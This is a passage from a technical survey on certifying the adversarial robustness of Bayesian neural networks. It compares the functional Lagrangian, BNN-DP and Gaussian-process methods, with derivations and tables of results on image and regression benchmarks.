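| LeNet, dropout | 0.03 | 0.0% | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| LeNet, dropout | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
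| VGG-16, dropout | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% |
| VGG-32, dropout | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.8% | 64.7% |
| VGG-64, dropout | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The functional Lagrangian improves every guarantee, but only the BNN at ε = 0.01 and 0.03 provably does better than guessing (50%). The abstract highlights the rise from 0% to 29% for VGG-64, which is a tighter bound but not evidence of useful detection. The attack on the BNN was also weak. The AUC under attack rises from 86.9% to 88.8% as ε increases, even though a larger ε cannot improve the true worst case.

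The dropout layer of the VGG networks has 128 units, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible dropout patterns. With linear multipliers, the method uses only the mean of each random weight, so it covers all the patterns in one calculation.

These runs used one or two processor cores. For the BNN, bound propagation took a median of about 40 seconds per image, and the functional Lagrangian added slightly less. For VGG-64, the corresponding times were 372 and 49 seconds. Using IBP for the bound propagation stage cut that stage's time for the BNN to about one second, and the guaranteed AUC at ε = 0.01 even rose slightly, to 67.5%.

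The second test measured decision robustness on the first 500 MNIST test images, using the six BNNs that Wicker and colleagues tested in 2020, with posteriors again truncated at three standard deviations. The baselines propagate the whole range of inputs and weights through the network, which is equivalent to using a single weight box that covers the entire truncated posterior. "FL" stands for the functional Lagrangian with neuron bounds from the named method.

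| Network | ε | IBP | FL with IBP | LBP | FL with LBP | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×128 | 0.025 | 43.8% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| 1×256 | 0.025 | 40.6% | 64.6% | 66.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 1×512 | 0.025 | 35.0% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
| 2×256 | 0.001 | 29.4% | 36.9% | 57.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| 2×512 | 0.001 | 46.0% | 63.4% | 79.6% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| 2×1024 | 0.001 | 18.4% | 19.6% | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% |

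For four of the six networks, the best certified share is within nine percentage points of the share that survived the attack. For 2×1024, about a third of the images remain undecided. The results depend heavily on the quality of the neuron limits. On every network, LBP alone certifies more images than the functional Lagrangian does with IBP limits. The improvement over LBP is slow to compute, as LBP took about 17 seconds on a P100 graphics processor and optimising the multipliers added about 520 seconds.

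The code is public, and *jax_verify*, a library of verification methods, includes the functional Lagrangian alongside IBP, CROWN and the triangle program.

### What a truncated posterior leaves out

The dual needs a bounded box Xₖ for every layer, because over an unbounded range the maximum of c(y) − θ·y is infinite unless θ is zero. A Gaussian posterior has unbounded support and so gives no such box, which is why Berrada and colleagues truncate it.

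*BNN-DP* objects that the resulting bound is not sound for the whole posterior. For a BNN with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, a cut at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior mass. This agrees with the mass formula, since such a network with two inputs and one output has 2,545 weights and biases, and 0.9973²⁵⁴⁵ is about 0.001. For the 2×128 digit classifier, which has 118,282 weights and biases, the same cut keeps a mass of about 10⁻¹³⁹.

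A certificate from the functional Lagrangian therefore applies to a different BNN, whose weights follow the truncated distribution. When Berrada and colleagues call an image robust "with probability 1", they mean under that distribution. They acknowledge the restriction to bounded support as a limitation.

Despite the tiny mass, a typical draw from the full posterior of the 2×128 network has only about 320 weights beyond three standard deviations. The cut leaves every mean unchanged and reduces each weight's standard deviation by only 1.3%. The averaged predictions of the two BNNs are therefore probably almost the same, especially for the very narrow posteriors in these experiments. But this is an estimate, and a certificate for the original BNN needs a proof.

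Such a proof can use the same correction as the 2018 work. Let η be the mass inside the cut, and suppose the truncated BNN gives class A at least D more probability than B throughout T. Outside the cut, the difference cannot be below −1, so for the full posterior

E[ p(A|x,w) − p(B|x,w) ] ≥ η D − (1 − η).

At three standard deviations, this correction is useless for the digit classifier. At five, η is 0.93, so a margin D above about 0.07 proves the decision for the whole Gaussian. The weight intervals become two thirds wider, which loosens the neuron limits, but this may be acceptable for a narrow posterior. For the small network, a cut at three standard deviations is enough. Multiplying the linear bound of 0.794 by the mass of 0.995 gives 0.790 for the full posterior, compared with 0.703 from the single box. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar correction in its bounds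 on the error on new data, where the probability of falling outside the cut also appears as a separate term.

No correction is needed if the deployed system draws its weights from the truncated distribution. This is easy when the weights are independent, because the system can redraw only the weights that fall outside their intervals, which are 0.27% of them. Redrawing the whole network whenever any weight fell outside its interval would take about 10¹³⁹ attempts. The Gaussian only approximates the true posterior, so there is no strong reason to prefer it to its truncated version. But the accuracy and uncertainty reported for the system should also come from the truncated BNN. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) takes this approach for controllers. Its method searches for intervals around the mean weights within which the controller is always safe, then changes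 the posterior so that the system rejects weights outside these intervals.

Dropout and HMC need no truncation, because their posteriors have finite support. But HMC violates the assumption that layers are independent, because each sample sets the weights of all layers together. The dual would have to carry a label identifying the sampled network through the layers, with separate multipliers for each network.

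Later work on variational autoencoders (VAEs) avoids the problem of lost mass because the random part has far fewer dimensions. A VAE encodes an input as a distribution over a latent vector, draws a vector from it and decodes that into an output. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) builds on the problem statement of Berrada and colleagues but does not use multipliers. It finds a box that contains the latent vector with probability at least 1 − δ for every input in T, then bounds the decoder's error over that box. The error bound therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each input, where δ accounts for the excluded mass. The method does not bound the average error, which could still be large because of rare latent vectors outside the box.

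## Averaging layer by layer

The functional Lagrangian can handle Gaussian weights only after the posterior is truncated. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2023) needs no truncation. It averages over the last layer's weights, then over those of the layer before, and so on back to the input. The resulting bounds hold for the whole Gaussian posterior and for every input in T.

### A backward recursion

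Let zₖ be the output of hidden layer k after the activation function φ, with z₀ = x. A BNN with K hidden layers computes zₖ = φ(Wₖ₋₁ zₖ₋₁), and its final output is W_K z_K. (A constant 1 appended to every zₖ takes care of the biases.) Let h be the function to average, which is a softmax probability in classification and the output itself in regression. Now define, starting from the last layer,

V_K(z) = E[ h(W_K z) ],
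Vₖ₋₁(z) = E[ Vₖ( φ(Wₖ₋₁ z) ) ],

where each expectation is over the weights of one layer only. The value function Vₖ(z) is the expected final result if layer k outputs z. Up to a change of notation, these are the functions that would make the functional Lagrangian exact if a verifier could use them as multipliers.

The theorem behind the method is that V₀(x) equals E[ h(fʷ(x)) ], the average to be bounded. The proof uses the law of total expectation, by which an average equals the average of its conditional averages. Fix all the weights except those of the last layer. Then z_K is a fixed vector, and averaging h(W_K z_K) over W_K gives V_K(z_K). So

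E[ h(fʷ(x)) ] = E[ V_K(z_K) ].

With all the weights before W_K₋₁ fixed, averaging V_K(z_K) over W_K₋₁ gives V_K₋₁(z_K₋₁). Repeating this step eventually gives V₀(x), which contains no random quantity. Like the functional Lagrangian, the recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent.

The value functions are too complicated to compute exactly, but bounds on them carry back through the recursion. If L(z) ≤ Vₖ(z) ≤ U(z) for every z that layer k can produce, then

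E[ L(φ(Wₖ₋₁ z)) ] ≤ Vₖ₋₁(z) ≤ E[ U(φ(Wₖ₋₁ z)) ],

because averaging preserves order. A verifier can therefore replace each value function by simpler functions above and below it. It minimises over x only at the end, after averaging over all the weights, so the adversary has to choose one input for the whole posterior.

### One layer with Gaussian weights

Suppose the bound on Vₖ is a linear function of the layer's outputs. Its average then depends only on the average output of each neuron. If the weights into a neuron are Gaussian with mean vector μ_w and covariance matrix Σ_w, the neuron's value ζ before the activation function is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables. It is therefore Gaussian too, with

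mean m(z) = μ_w·z and variance s(z) = zᵀ Σ_w z.

The method assumes that different neurons have independent weights, though the weights into the same neuron may be correlated. If weights were correlated across neurons or layers, a verifier would again have to divide up the space of weights.

For a Gaussian ζ with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after a ReLU has a closed form:

g(μ, σ) = (μ/2) [ 1 + erf( μ/(σ√2) ) ] + (σ/√(2π)) exp( −μ²/(2σ²) ).

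This is about 0.4σ when μ = 0, practically μ when μ is many standard deviations above zero, and practically 0 when μ is far below zero.

For the earlier neuron with 784 inputs, this formula gives much tighter bounds than the weight box because it uses the distribution of the sum instead of the extreme values of its terms. The weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, and all inputs equal 0.5, so ζ has a standard deviation of 0.7 and an average of 0.279 after the ReLU. A weight box of ±5σ allowed any output from 0 to 98. If every input may change by up to 0.025, the standard deviation lies between 0.665 and 0.735, and the average output lies between 0.265 and 0.293.

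The same neuron also explains much of the difference from linear multipliers, which use the correct mean of ζ, 0, but relax the ReLU over the whole range from −98 to 98. The triangle's chord has height 49 at 0, so the upper bound on the average output is 49 instead of 0.279.

### A tangent below and a plane above

The function g is curved, so the method encloses it between linear functions before moving to the previous layer. This is easy because g is convex. To show convexity, we can write ζ = μ + σξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian. For any fixed ξ, this is linear in μ and σ, so max(0, μ + σξ) is convex in them. Since g is the average of these convex functions over ξ, it is convex too.

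The average output is also convex in z. The mean m(z) is linear, the standard deviation √s(z) is convex, and g never decreases as σ grows. A tangent to a convex function never lies above it, so the tangent at any chosen z is a valid lower bound.

An upper bound requires a plane that lies above the function at every corner of the region. In z-space the region may have too many corners to check, since a 128-dimensional box has 2¹²⁸. *BNN-DP* therefore bounds g over the two-dimensional set of possible means and standard deviations. It then substitutes the linear function m(z) for the mean and a linear upper bound on √s(z) for the standard deviation.

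As an example, take a neuron with one input z in [−1, 1], a fixed weight of 1 and a random bias with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tangent at 0 and the chord give

0.399 + 0.5z ≤ E[ ReLU(z + bias) ] ≤ 0.583 + 0.5z.

The gap is 0.184 everywhere, although a single draw of the neuron's output can be arbitrarily large.

The published recipe fits the upper plane through the three highest points on the edge of the two-dimensional region. If that region is a rectangle, the value of g at the fourth corner can lie above the plane. For means in [−1, 0] and standard deviations in [0.5, 1], the plane has height −0.116 at the fourth corner, where g is 0.004. A verifier can fix this by checking all four corners and raising the plane if necessary.

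For activation functions other than the ReLU, the method first encloses the function between piecewise linear ones, whose averages have similar formulas.

### The small network again

In the small network f(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x), w2 has mean 2, so for the average logit the recursion gives

V₁(z) = 2z and V₀(x) = 2 g(x, 0.1x).

The mean of w1·x is ten standard deviations above zero, so g(x, 0.1x) differs from x by less than 10⁻²⁴. The average logit therefore lies between 1.8 and 2.2 for x in T = [0.9, 1.1]. The interval's width of 0.4 comes entirely from variation in x.

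The weight box of ±2σ gave [1.152, 3.168] for 91% of the posterior but no finite bound on the average logit. The recursion gives a finite bound because it uses the mean of w2 directly and doesn't need a lower bound on w2.

### Regions and tails

With one hidden layer and a regression task, a single linear step is enough because V_K is exactly linear. With a second hidden layer, the bounds on V₁ must hold for every possible output of the first hidden layer, and Gaussian weights make the range of those outputs unbounded. A single linear function then gives a very loose bound. For example, if V₁(z₁, z₂) = g(z₁ − z₂, 1) for two ReLU outputs z₁ and z₂, any linear upper bound that holds for all nonnegative z₁ and z₂ is at least 5.4 at z₁ = z₂ = 5, where the true value is 0.4.

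The method therefore divides the possible values of ζ into regions and uses a separate linear bound in each. If Vₖ ≤ Aⱼ·φ(ζ) + bⱼ in region Zⱼ, then

Vₖ₋₁(z) ≤ Σⱼ ( bⱼ P(ζ in Zⱼ) + Aⱼ·E[ φ(ζ); ζ in Zⱼ ] ).

Here E[ φ(ζ); ζ in Zⱼ ] is the expectation of a quantity that equals φ(ζ) when ζ is in Zⱼ and 0 otherwise. Both terms depend on z, so the method again encloses them between linear functions.

The method first looks for one main box that holds at least a share 1 − ε′ of the probability for every z considered, and it can divide this box further. Everything outside the box forms another region. If the neurons are independent, the probability of the main box is a product of error functions, as for a weight box, but with one factor per neuron instead of one per weight. For a layer of 128 neurons, a box with limits of about ±3.95 standard deviations for each neuron holds 99% of the probability.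 For the neuron with 784 inputs, that means ±2.8, compared with ±98 from the weight box. Wicker and colleagues name the need to bound and partition weight space as the main limitation of their approach.

For a single neuron with limits a and b, let a₊ and b₊ be the limits with negative values replaced by 0. Then

E[ ReLU(ζ); a ≤ ζ ≤ b ] = E[ ReLU(ζ − a₊) ] − E[ ReLU(ζ − b₊) ] + a₊ P(ζ ≥ a₊) − b₊ P(ζ ≥ b₊),

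so the same function g supplies the expectations. For an unbounded tail that starts at t ≥ 0, the exact value is

E[ ζ; ζ ≥ t ] = (m/2) [ 1 − erf( (t − m)/√(2s) ) ] + √(s/(2π)) exp( −(t − m)²/(2s) ).

The Gaussian density falls much faster than any linear function grows, so a distant tail adds very little even though ζ has no upper limit there. With m = 0, s = 1 and t = 4, the tail contributes 0.00013.

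Several of the corresponding formulas in *BNN-DP* contain errors. The formula for a bounded interval shifts ζ up instead of down. When a region limits several neurons at once, the printed derivation omits a factor from the result for each neuron, namely the probability that the others are within their limits. The simplified tail bound, m₊/2 + √(s/(2π)), holds only if the tail starts at or above the mean. For m = 10, s = 1 and t = 0, it gives 5.4, but the true value is 10. The printed limits of the main box also swap the maximum and minimum over z. These errors do not affect the recursion or its proof, but an implementation needs the corrected formulas for its bounds to be sound.

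### From logits to a decision

Classification adds the softmax, which *BNN-DP* handles by dividing the possible logit vectors into regions as well. Within a region, the probability of class c is at least its minimum there, so

E[ p(c|x,w) ] ≥ Σⱼ ( min of softmax_c on Zⱼ ) · P( fʷ(x) in Zⱼ ).

Replacing the minima with maxima gives an upper bound. The region outside the main box contributes at least 0 and at most its own probability.

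With just one box and its outside region, there is a simple test for whether class A beats a rival B. Let Lⱼ and Uⱼ be the lower and upper limits of logit j in the box, and let P be a lower bound on the probability that the logits are in the box for any x in T. Then A has the higher averaged probability if

exp(U_B) − exp(L_A) + (1/P − 1) Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ) < 0.

The last term covers the case where every network with logits outside the box gives B probability 1. For the small network, let class 1 have logit f and class 0 have logit 0, and take a box with f between 1 and 3. The condition then requires P to exceed about 0.925. The true probability is at least 0.99 throughout T, so the test proves the decision.

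More regions give a tighter bound on the probability itself. With one cut at a logit of 1.3, at least 98.1% of the networks are above the cut at every x in T, which gives a bound of 0.981 · 0.786 = 0.771. Cuts at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 raise the bound to 0.838, close to the true minimum of 0.855. These figures use exact probabilities for the regions, but in a larger network the method has to bound them layer by layer and loses some precision each time.

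For a fixed number of regions, the running time is polynomial in the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. But refining the regions by splitting every neuron's range makes their number grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Halving the ranges of 128 neurons would give 2¹²⁸ regions, while halving only the three most variable ones gives eight. *BNN-DP* argues that in practice only a few neurons are active and matter much. Almost all its experiments used two regions per hidden layer, the main box and everything outside it, which avoided the exponential growth but approximated each value function only coarsely.

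### Experiments with fully connected networks

Adams et al. compared their method with the functional Lagrangian, with posteriors truncated at three and at five standard deviations. The BNNs had Gaussian posteriors from two versions of variational inference, and all experiments ran on an eight-core processor.

The simplest task was learning a noisy sine curve with one input. For a BNN with one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons, the functional Lagrangian bounded the average output within [−7.07, 9.31] when the posterior was truncated at three standard deviations, and still only within [−1.68, 0.59] when it was truncated at one. For a BNN with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the corresponding ranges were [−0.65, 1.54] and [0.23, 0.71]. The bounds from *BNN-DP* were tighter in both cases, although they covered the full posterior. The shallower BNN's truncated ranges were wider because its posterior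 variance was higher.

The larger regression tests used a two-input version of the sine task and Kin8nm, a data set about the movements of an eight-link robot arm. The table gives the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the average output over an ε-ball, averaged over 100 test points. A smaller distance is better. "FL" again stands for the functional Lagrangian.

| Task and network | ε | BNN-DP | FL, cut at 3σ | FL, cut at 5σ |
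|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 1×64 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Sine, 1×512 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Sine, 2×256 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 92.1 | 599.3 |
| Sine, 3×256 | 0.0005 | 14.18 | 2,882 | 275,408 |
| Kin8nm, 1×64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Kin8nm, 1×512 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| Kin8nm, 2×256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 | 9,421 |
| Kin8nm, 3×256 | 0.0005 | 69.49 | 21,877,545 | 3,441,471 |

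With one hidden layer, the width of the bounds hardly depends on the number of neurons, because the last value function is exactly linear. With more layers the bounds widen quickly, even though the experiments used smaller input regions for the deeper BNNs. At three layers of 256 neurons they are probably too wide to be useful, although the baseline's bounds are between about 200 and 315,000 times as wide. Both methods took similar computing time, about eight seconds on the sine task.

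The last row also raises doubts about the baseline. A cut at three standard deviations leaves smaller weight intervals than a cut at five, so the best attainable bound should be tighter, but the reported width is more than six times as large. The optimisation of the multipliers may have stopped far from the optimum.

The comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST uses the certified radius, which is the largest ε for which the method could prove that the decision stays the same. The figures are averages over 100 test images, and a larger radius is better.

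| Network | Fashion-MNIST: BNN-DP | FL, 3σ | FL, 5σ | MNIST: BNN-DP | FL, 3σ | FL, 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×64 | 0.0128 | 0.0080 | 0.0077 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 | 0.0090 |
| 1×128 | 0.0065 | 0.0045 | 0.0041 | 0.0145 | 0.0131 | 0.0091 |
| 1×512 | 0.0092 | 0.0048 | 0.0044 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 | 0.0070 |
| 2×64 | 0.0048 | 0.0026 | 0.0024 | 0.0073 | 0.0042 | 0.0041 |
| 2×256 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
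| 3×64 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |

*BNN-DP* certified larger radii for every fully connected network. Its introduction puts the average improvement on Fashion-MNIST at 93%. The tabulated radii give about 86% against the cut at five standard deviations and 69% against the cut at three. The introduction also describes the method as around three orders of magnitude faster there, mainly because it uses simple intervals for the softmax where the functional Lagrangian enumerates possible maxima. (On convolutional networks, the functional Lagrangian certified the larger radii.)

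The gain is much smaller than in regression, where some widths differed by a factor of more than 100,000. The radii are also small in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.015 allows each pixel to change by just under four steps of 1/255, and 0.0032 allows less than one. The comparison includes no attack, so it is unclear how much larger the true radii are. Still, these bounds apply to the averaged decision of the original BNN, with its whole Gaussian posterior. Neither a truncated posterior nor a weight box with little mass can provide such bounds.

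### Certified bounds for Gaussian processes

The layer-by-layer method uses ideas from earlier work on Gaussian processes, for which sound bounds over a whole input region are easier to obtain. In a Gaussian process, the function values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For regression, the posterior mean at each input has a closed form, which takes care of the averaging over the posterior and leaves only the optimisation over inputs.

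*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* computes lower and upper bounds on the range of predictions over the region and tightens them by branch and bound. This covers decision robustness for both regression and classification. In their 2018 work, Cardelli and colleagues had instead bounded the probability that a function drawn from the process changes by more than δ anywhere in the region. They used the Borell–TIS inequality, which limits how far the maximum of a Gaussian process can rise above its expected value. For a process with mean zero, let M be the expected maximum over T and σ² the largest variance at any input in T. Then for every u > M,

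Prob( maximum over T > u ) ≤ exp( −(u − M)²/(2σ²) ).

It applies to the difference between the function's values at x₀ and at x, minus the mean of that difference. Suppose the mean can fall by at most 0.1 on T, M is 0.3, σ is 0.2 and δ is 1. The random part must then rise above 0.9 for the function to fall by more than δ. The probability of this is at most exp(−0.6²/0.08) ≈ 0.011. One calculation covers infinitely many inputs, but it requires a sound upper bound on M.

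Cardelli and colleagues also applied their method to a deep fully connected network on MNIST, using the fact that certain random networks approach a Gaussian process as their layers become infinitely wide. The guarantee holds for the limiting process and does not carry over to a network of finite width without a bound on the difference between the two. A trained BNN also does not generally satisfy the assumptions of the limit, which typically require independent, identically distributed weights.

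### Networks as mixtures of Gaussian processes

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) later bounded that remaining difference for finite, trained networks. It approximates the distribution of a BNN's outputs by a weighted mixture of Gaussians and proves a bound on the approximation error, measured in 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

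The method works forwards through the network, one layer at a time. At a fixed input, the first layer's values before the activation are exactly Gaussian. The method replaces this Gaussian with a finite set of points, each given the total probability of the values closest to it, and passes the points through the activation function. In the next layer, each point combines with the Gaussian weights to give another Gaussian, so the points together give a mixture of Gaussians. The method merges similar components if there are too many, then repeats these steps for the following layer.

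Let eₖ be the error bound before activation layer k, cₖ the error from merging components and dₖ the error from replacing the mixture by points. Then

e₁ = 0,  eₖ₊₁ = Lₖ (eₖ + cₖ + dₖ),

where Lₖ limits how much the activation and the next layer's random weights can magnify a distance. For a ReLU layer, it is a bound on the root-mean-square norm of the next weight matrix.

In the small network at x = 1, w1·x has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The best two-point approximation puts half the probability at 0.920 and half at 1.080, with an error of 0.060. The root-mean-square size of w2 is 2.01, so the error in the logit is at most 0.121. Under this approximation, the logit is a mixture of two Gaussians with means 1.84 and 2.16, and the averaged probability for class 1 is 0.878. Since the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, the true averaged probability is within 0.030 of this, so it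 is at least 0.848.

Adams and colleagues prove that enough points and components make the error bound arbitrarily small. In the worst case, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. Usually, though, a few neurons have most of the variance, so a single point is enough for many of the others. The table compares measured errors with the proven bounds, averaged over 100 test images, with ten points per component. Both are relative to the root-mean-square size of the approximating outputs.

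| BNN | Measured error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1×128 | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, 2×128 | 0.0013 | 0.449 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1×128 | 0.0002 | 0.070 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2×128 | 0.028 | 1.455 |

The approximations are very good, but the proven bounds are roughly 50 to 400 times larger than the measured errors. With a bound of 1.455, the error could be larger than the typical output, so the bound barely constrains the prediction. Much of the looseness comes from multiplying by a bound on the matrix norm at every layer. Dropout networks were harder to approximate because their output distributions have many separate peaks. For a dropout network with 64 hidden units, keeping 10,000 components instead of 10 reduced the proven bound from 0.94 to 0.36.

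These bounds hold only at a finite set of chosen inputs, so they do not rule out adversarial examples between those inputs. For the small network, a limit on the slope extends the bound to the whole region T. The averaged probability changes by at most about 0.5 per unit of x, and every point of T is within 0.1 of x = 1, so the bound falls from 0.848 to 0.798. With 784 pixels the correction is usually much larger, because the ε-ball has a Euclidean radius of 28ε and the slope limit comes from multiplying the norms of all the weight matrices. In the journal version, published in January 2026, Adams and colleagues leave approximations that hold on whole input regions to future research, and give the robustness of BNNs as the example.

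*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from neural networks to general functions with piecewise limited slopes. It also allows the starting distribution to be uncertain, within a Wasserstein distance θ of a known one. The benchmarks include a ten-dimensional system and the steering of a simple car, and under some conditions the error bound stays finite over an infinite number of time steps. A set of starting distributions could in principle represent an input region, since the set around x₀ includes a point distribution at every input within Euclidean distance θ of x₀. For an image classifier, however, a Euclidean ball that contains the usual ε-ball would also contain images in which a single pixel changes by 28ε.

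## Limits of scale: training, input size and architecture

Many certificates for Bayesian image classifiers depend on how the BNN was trained. After ordinary training, a BNN may resist standard attacks, but the bounds on its predictions are usually too loose to prove robustness at perturbation sizes of practical interest. In 2021 Wicker and colleagues therefore changed the likelihood so that the posterior gives more probability to weights whose robustness is easy to prove.

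### A likelihood that includes the worst case

The ordinary likelihood of a training image x with label y depends only on the network's output at x. The robust likelihood mixes it with the lowest probability that the network gives to y anywhere in a ball of radius η around x:

p_rob(y|x,w) = λ p(y|x,w) + (1 − λ) min over x′ of p(y|x′,w), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ η for every i.

Setting λ = 1 recovers the ordinary likelihood. The main experiments used λ = 0.25, which gave the worst case three times the weight of the original image.

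Suppose two weight vectors both give the correct label a probability of 0.9 at x, but the lowest probability in the ball is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Their ordinary likelihoods are equal, but their robust likelihoods are 0.825 and 0.30, a ratio of 2.75. Over ten such images, the ratio would be about 25,000 to one in favour of the robust weights.

The robust likelihoods of the different labels need not sum to one, because each label has its own worst input, although Wicker and colleagues call the robust likelihood a well-defined probability. If a two-class network gives class A a probability of 0.7 at x and between 0.6 and 0.8 in the ball, the robust likelihood is 0.625 for A and 0.225 for B. One could assign the missing 0.15 to an extra outcome that never occurs in the data. The shortfall affects how the posterior should be interpreted, but not the certificates, which apply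 to whatever distribution over weights the training produces.

The exact minimum is NP-hard to compute, so training uses a lower bound from IBP instead. This bound is fast to compute because the weights are fixed at this point. For VI, each training step draws a weight vector from the current Gaussian, computes the ordinary and worst-case probabilities for a batch of images, and takes the logarithm of their mixture. Since the IBP bound is differentiable, gradients can adjust the Gaussian's means and variances as usual. HMC uses the same mixture in its energy function.

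An attack such as PGD could estimate the minimum instead, but its estimate is never below the true minimum, so training can raise the estimate without improving a worse input that the attack missed. Raising the IBP bound always raises a guaranteed lower bound on the true minimum. It also favours weights for which IBP is tight, which helps the verifier later.

This training does not use weight boxes. It makes individual networks easier to verify over an input region but does not directly narrow the posterior.

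### Results on three image collections

Wicker and colleagues trained BNNs with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and tested them at ε = 0.1. Of the five inference methods they compared, SWAG gave the best result on MNIST. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weight vectors that ordinary gradient training passes through.

With the ordinary likelihood, no MNIST images could be certified. Training on PGD attacks brought the share of images on which PGD failed to around 80%, but the certified share was still zero. With the IBP likelihood, accuracy and resistance to PGD were similar, and the certified share rose to 75%. On Fashion-MNIST it reached 73%, but PGD training also raised the certified share noticeably when LBP was used to compute the bounds, so IBP training isn't always necessary for a certificate.

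The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network and ε = 1/255. Accuracy was around 60%, and the certified share reached about 50%. IBP training roughly doubled the average certified radius when measured with linear bounds, so the gain does not come only from verifying with the method used in training.

On MNIST, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified share for BayesByBackprop by about 50 percentage points. Choosing η below the ε used in the test made the certificates worse, and a much larger η could disrupt training. Wicker and colleagues also tried drawing the radius from a Rayleigh or an exponential distribution, which helped slightly with PGD training and hurt with IBP training.

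All these certificates apply to the average of a fixed list of sampled networks. They are sound for a deployed system that keeps the same list, but they do not cover the exact average over the Gaussian from which the networks were sampled.

### The price in accuracy

Robust training can cost a lot of accuracy. The BNN for two German traffic signs in the 2023 preprint is an example. With ordinary training Wicker and colleagues reached 98% accuracy, but they could not certify robustness or uncertainty for any image they tested. With the robust likelihood they reported certificates for 53.8% of the images, but accuracy fell to 72%, which they considered too low for deployment. (The doubt about the mass of the weight boxes affects the certificates, not the accuracy.)

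*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, the work on controllers mentioned earlier, instead restricts the posterior after training to weights that are provably safe. This guarantees that P_safe is 1, whereas the robust likelihood only encourages robustness.

The cut suits a controller because a controller has one safety requirement for the whole system, whereas an image classifier has one for each image. Weights that are safe for one image may fail on another, so the weights left after the cut would have to be safe for every image, including unseen ones. Choosing a new cut for each image would not help, because that would require knowing the correct label in advance.

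### Larger images and deeper networks

In 2024 Wicker and colleagues tested the effect of image size on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. The same images are available at several resolutions from 28×28 to 224×224 pixels. The BNN had two convolutional layers, a pooling layer and a fully connected layer of 50 neurons, and was trained with the robust likelihood. The lower bounds on the averaged probability fell sharply as the resolution rose, but were still non-trivial at 128×128 (16,384 inputs).

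The BNN was also tested on images of digits and clothing, to see whether its confidence could be proved to stay below 0.8. For very small ε, the proof succeeded more often for digits than for clothing. At an input size of 224×224, the method produced no useful certificates of uncertainty.

More pixels do not necessarily make a classifier less robust. For a linear logit a·x, the largest drop within the ε-ball is ε Σ|aᵢ|. This sum is unchanged if we replace each pixel by four copies, each with a quarter of the weight. But if the weights have varying signs and Σaᵢ² stays the same, the sum grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which is a factor of eight from 28×28 to 224×224. The fully connected layer also grows with the resolution unless the pooling layer reduces every image to the same size, so the X-ray experiment may have varied both the input size and the number of weights.

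Another 2024 test used three classes of traffic signs and a three-layer convolutional BNN. The network was 96% accurate despite robust training, but the certificates extended only to ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one colour step. Ordinary stored images differ by whole steps, so no other stored image lies within ε of the original. The certificate covers differences that arise after an image is loaded, for example from rescaling or rounding.

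*BNN-DP* had a similar difficulty with convolutional networks. Adams and colleagues used dropout in the convolutional layers and Gaussian weights in the fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10 the average certified radius was 0.00007 with two convolutional layers (about a fiftieth of a colour step) and 0.00011 with three (about a thirty-fifth). On Fashion-MNIST it was about 0.0006, compared with 0.0128 for the best fully connected BNN.

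The following table lists these tests. The rows with years are from Wicker and colleagues, and a dash means the text gives no number. The weight counts for CIFAR-10 and for BNN-DP assume filters that move one pixel at a time without padding. The 2021 CIFAR-10 row has two counts because the paper and its supplement describe different networks.

| Test | Inputs | Weights | Inference | ε | Result | Time per image |
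|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, MNIST | 784 | 407,050 | SWAG | 0.1 | 75% certified | – |
| 2021, Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 407,050 | best of five | 0.1 | 73% certified | – |
| 2021, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.55 or 2.8 million | SWAG | 1/255 | 50% certified | – |
| 2023, two traffic signs | 2,352 | 471,000 | VI | 2/255 | 53.8% certified | 34.2 s |
| 2024, three traffic signs | – | – | VI | up to 0.001 | non-trivial bounds | – |
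| 2024, chest X-rays | 16,384 | – | VI | – | non-trivial bounds | – |
| BNN-DP, Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 63,000 to 81,000 | dropout and VI | 0.00061 to 0.00065 | average radius | 3.7 s |
| BNN-DP, CIFAR-10, convolutional | 3,072 | 16,000 to 28,000 | dropout and VI | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | average radius | 1.8 s |

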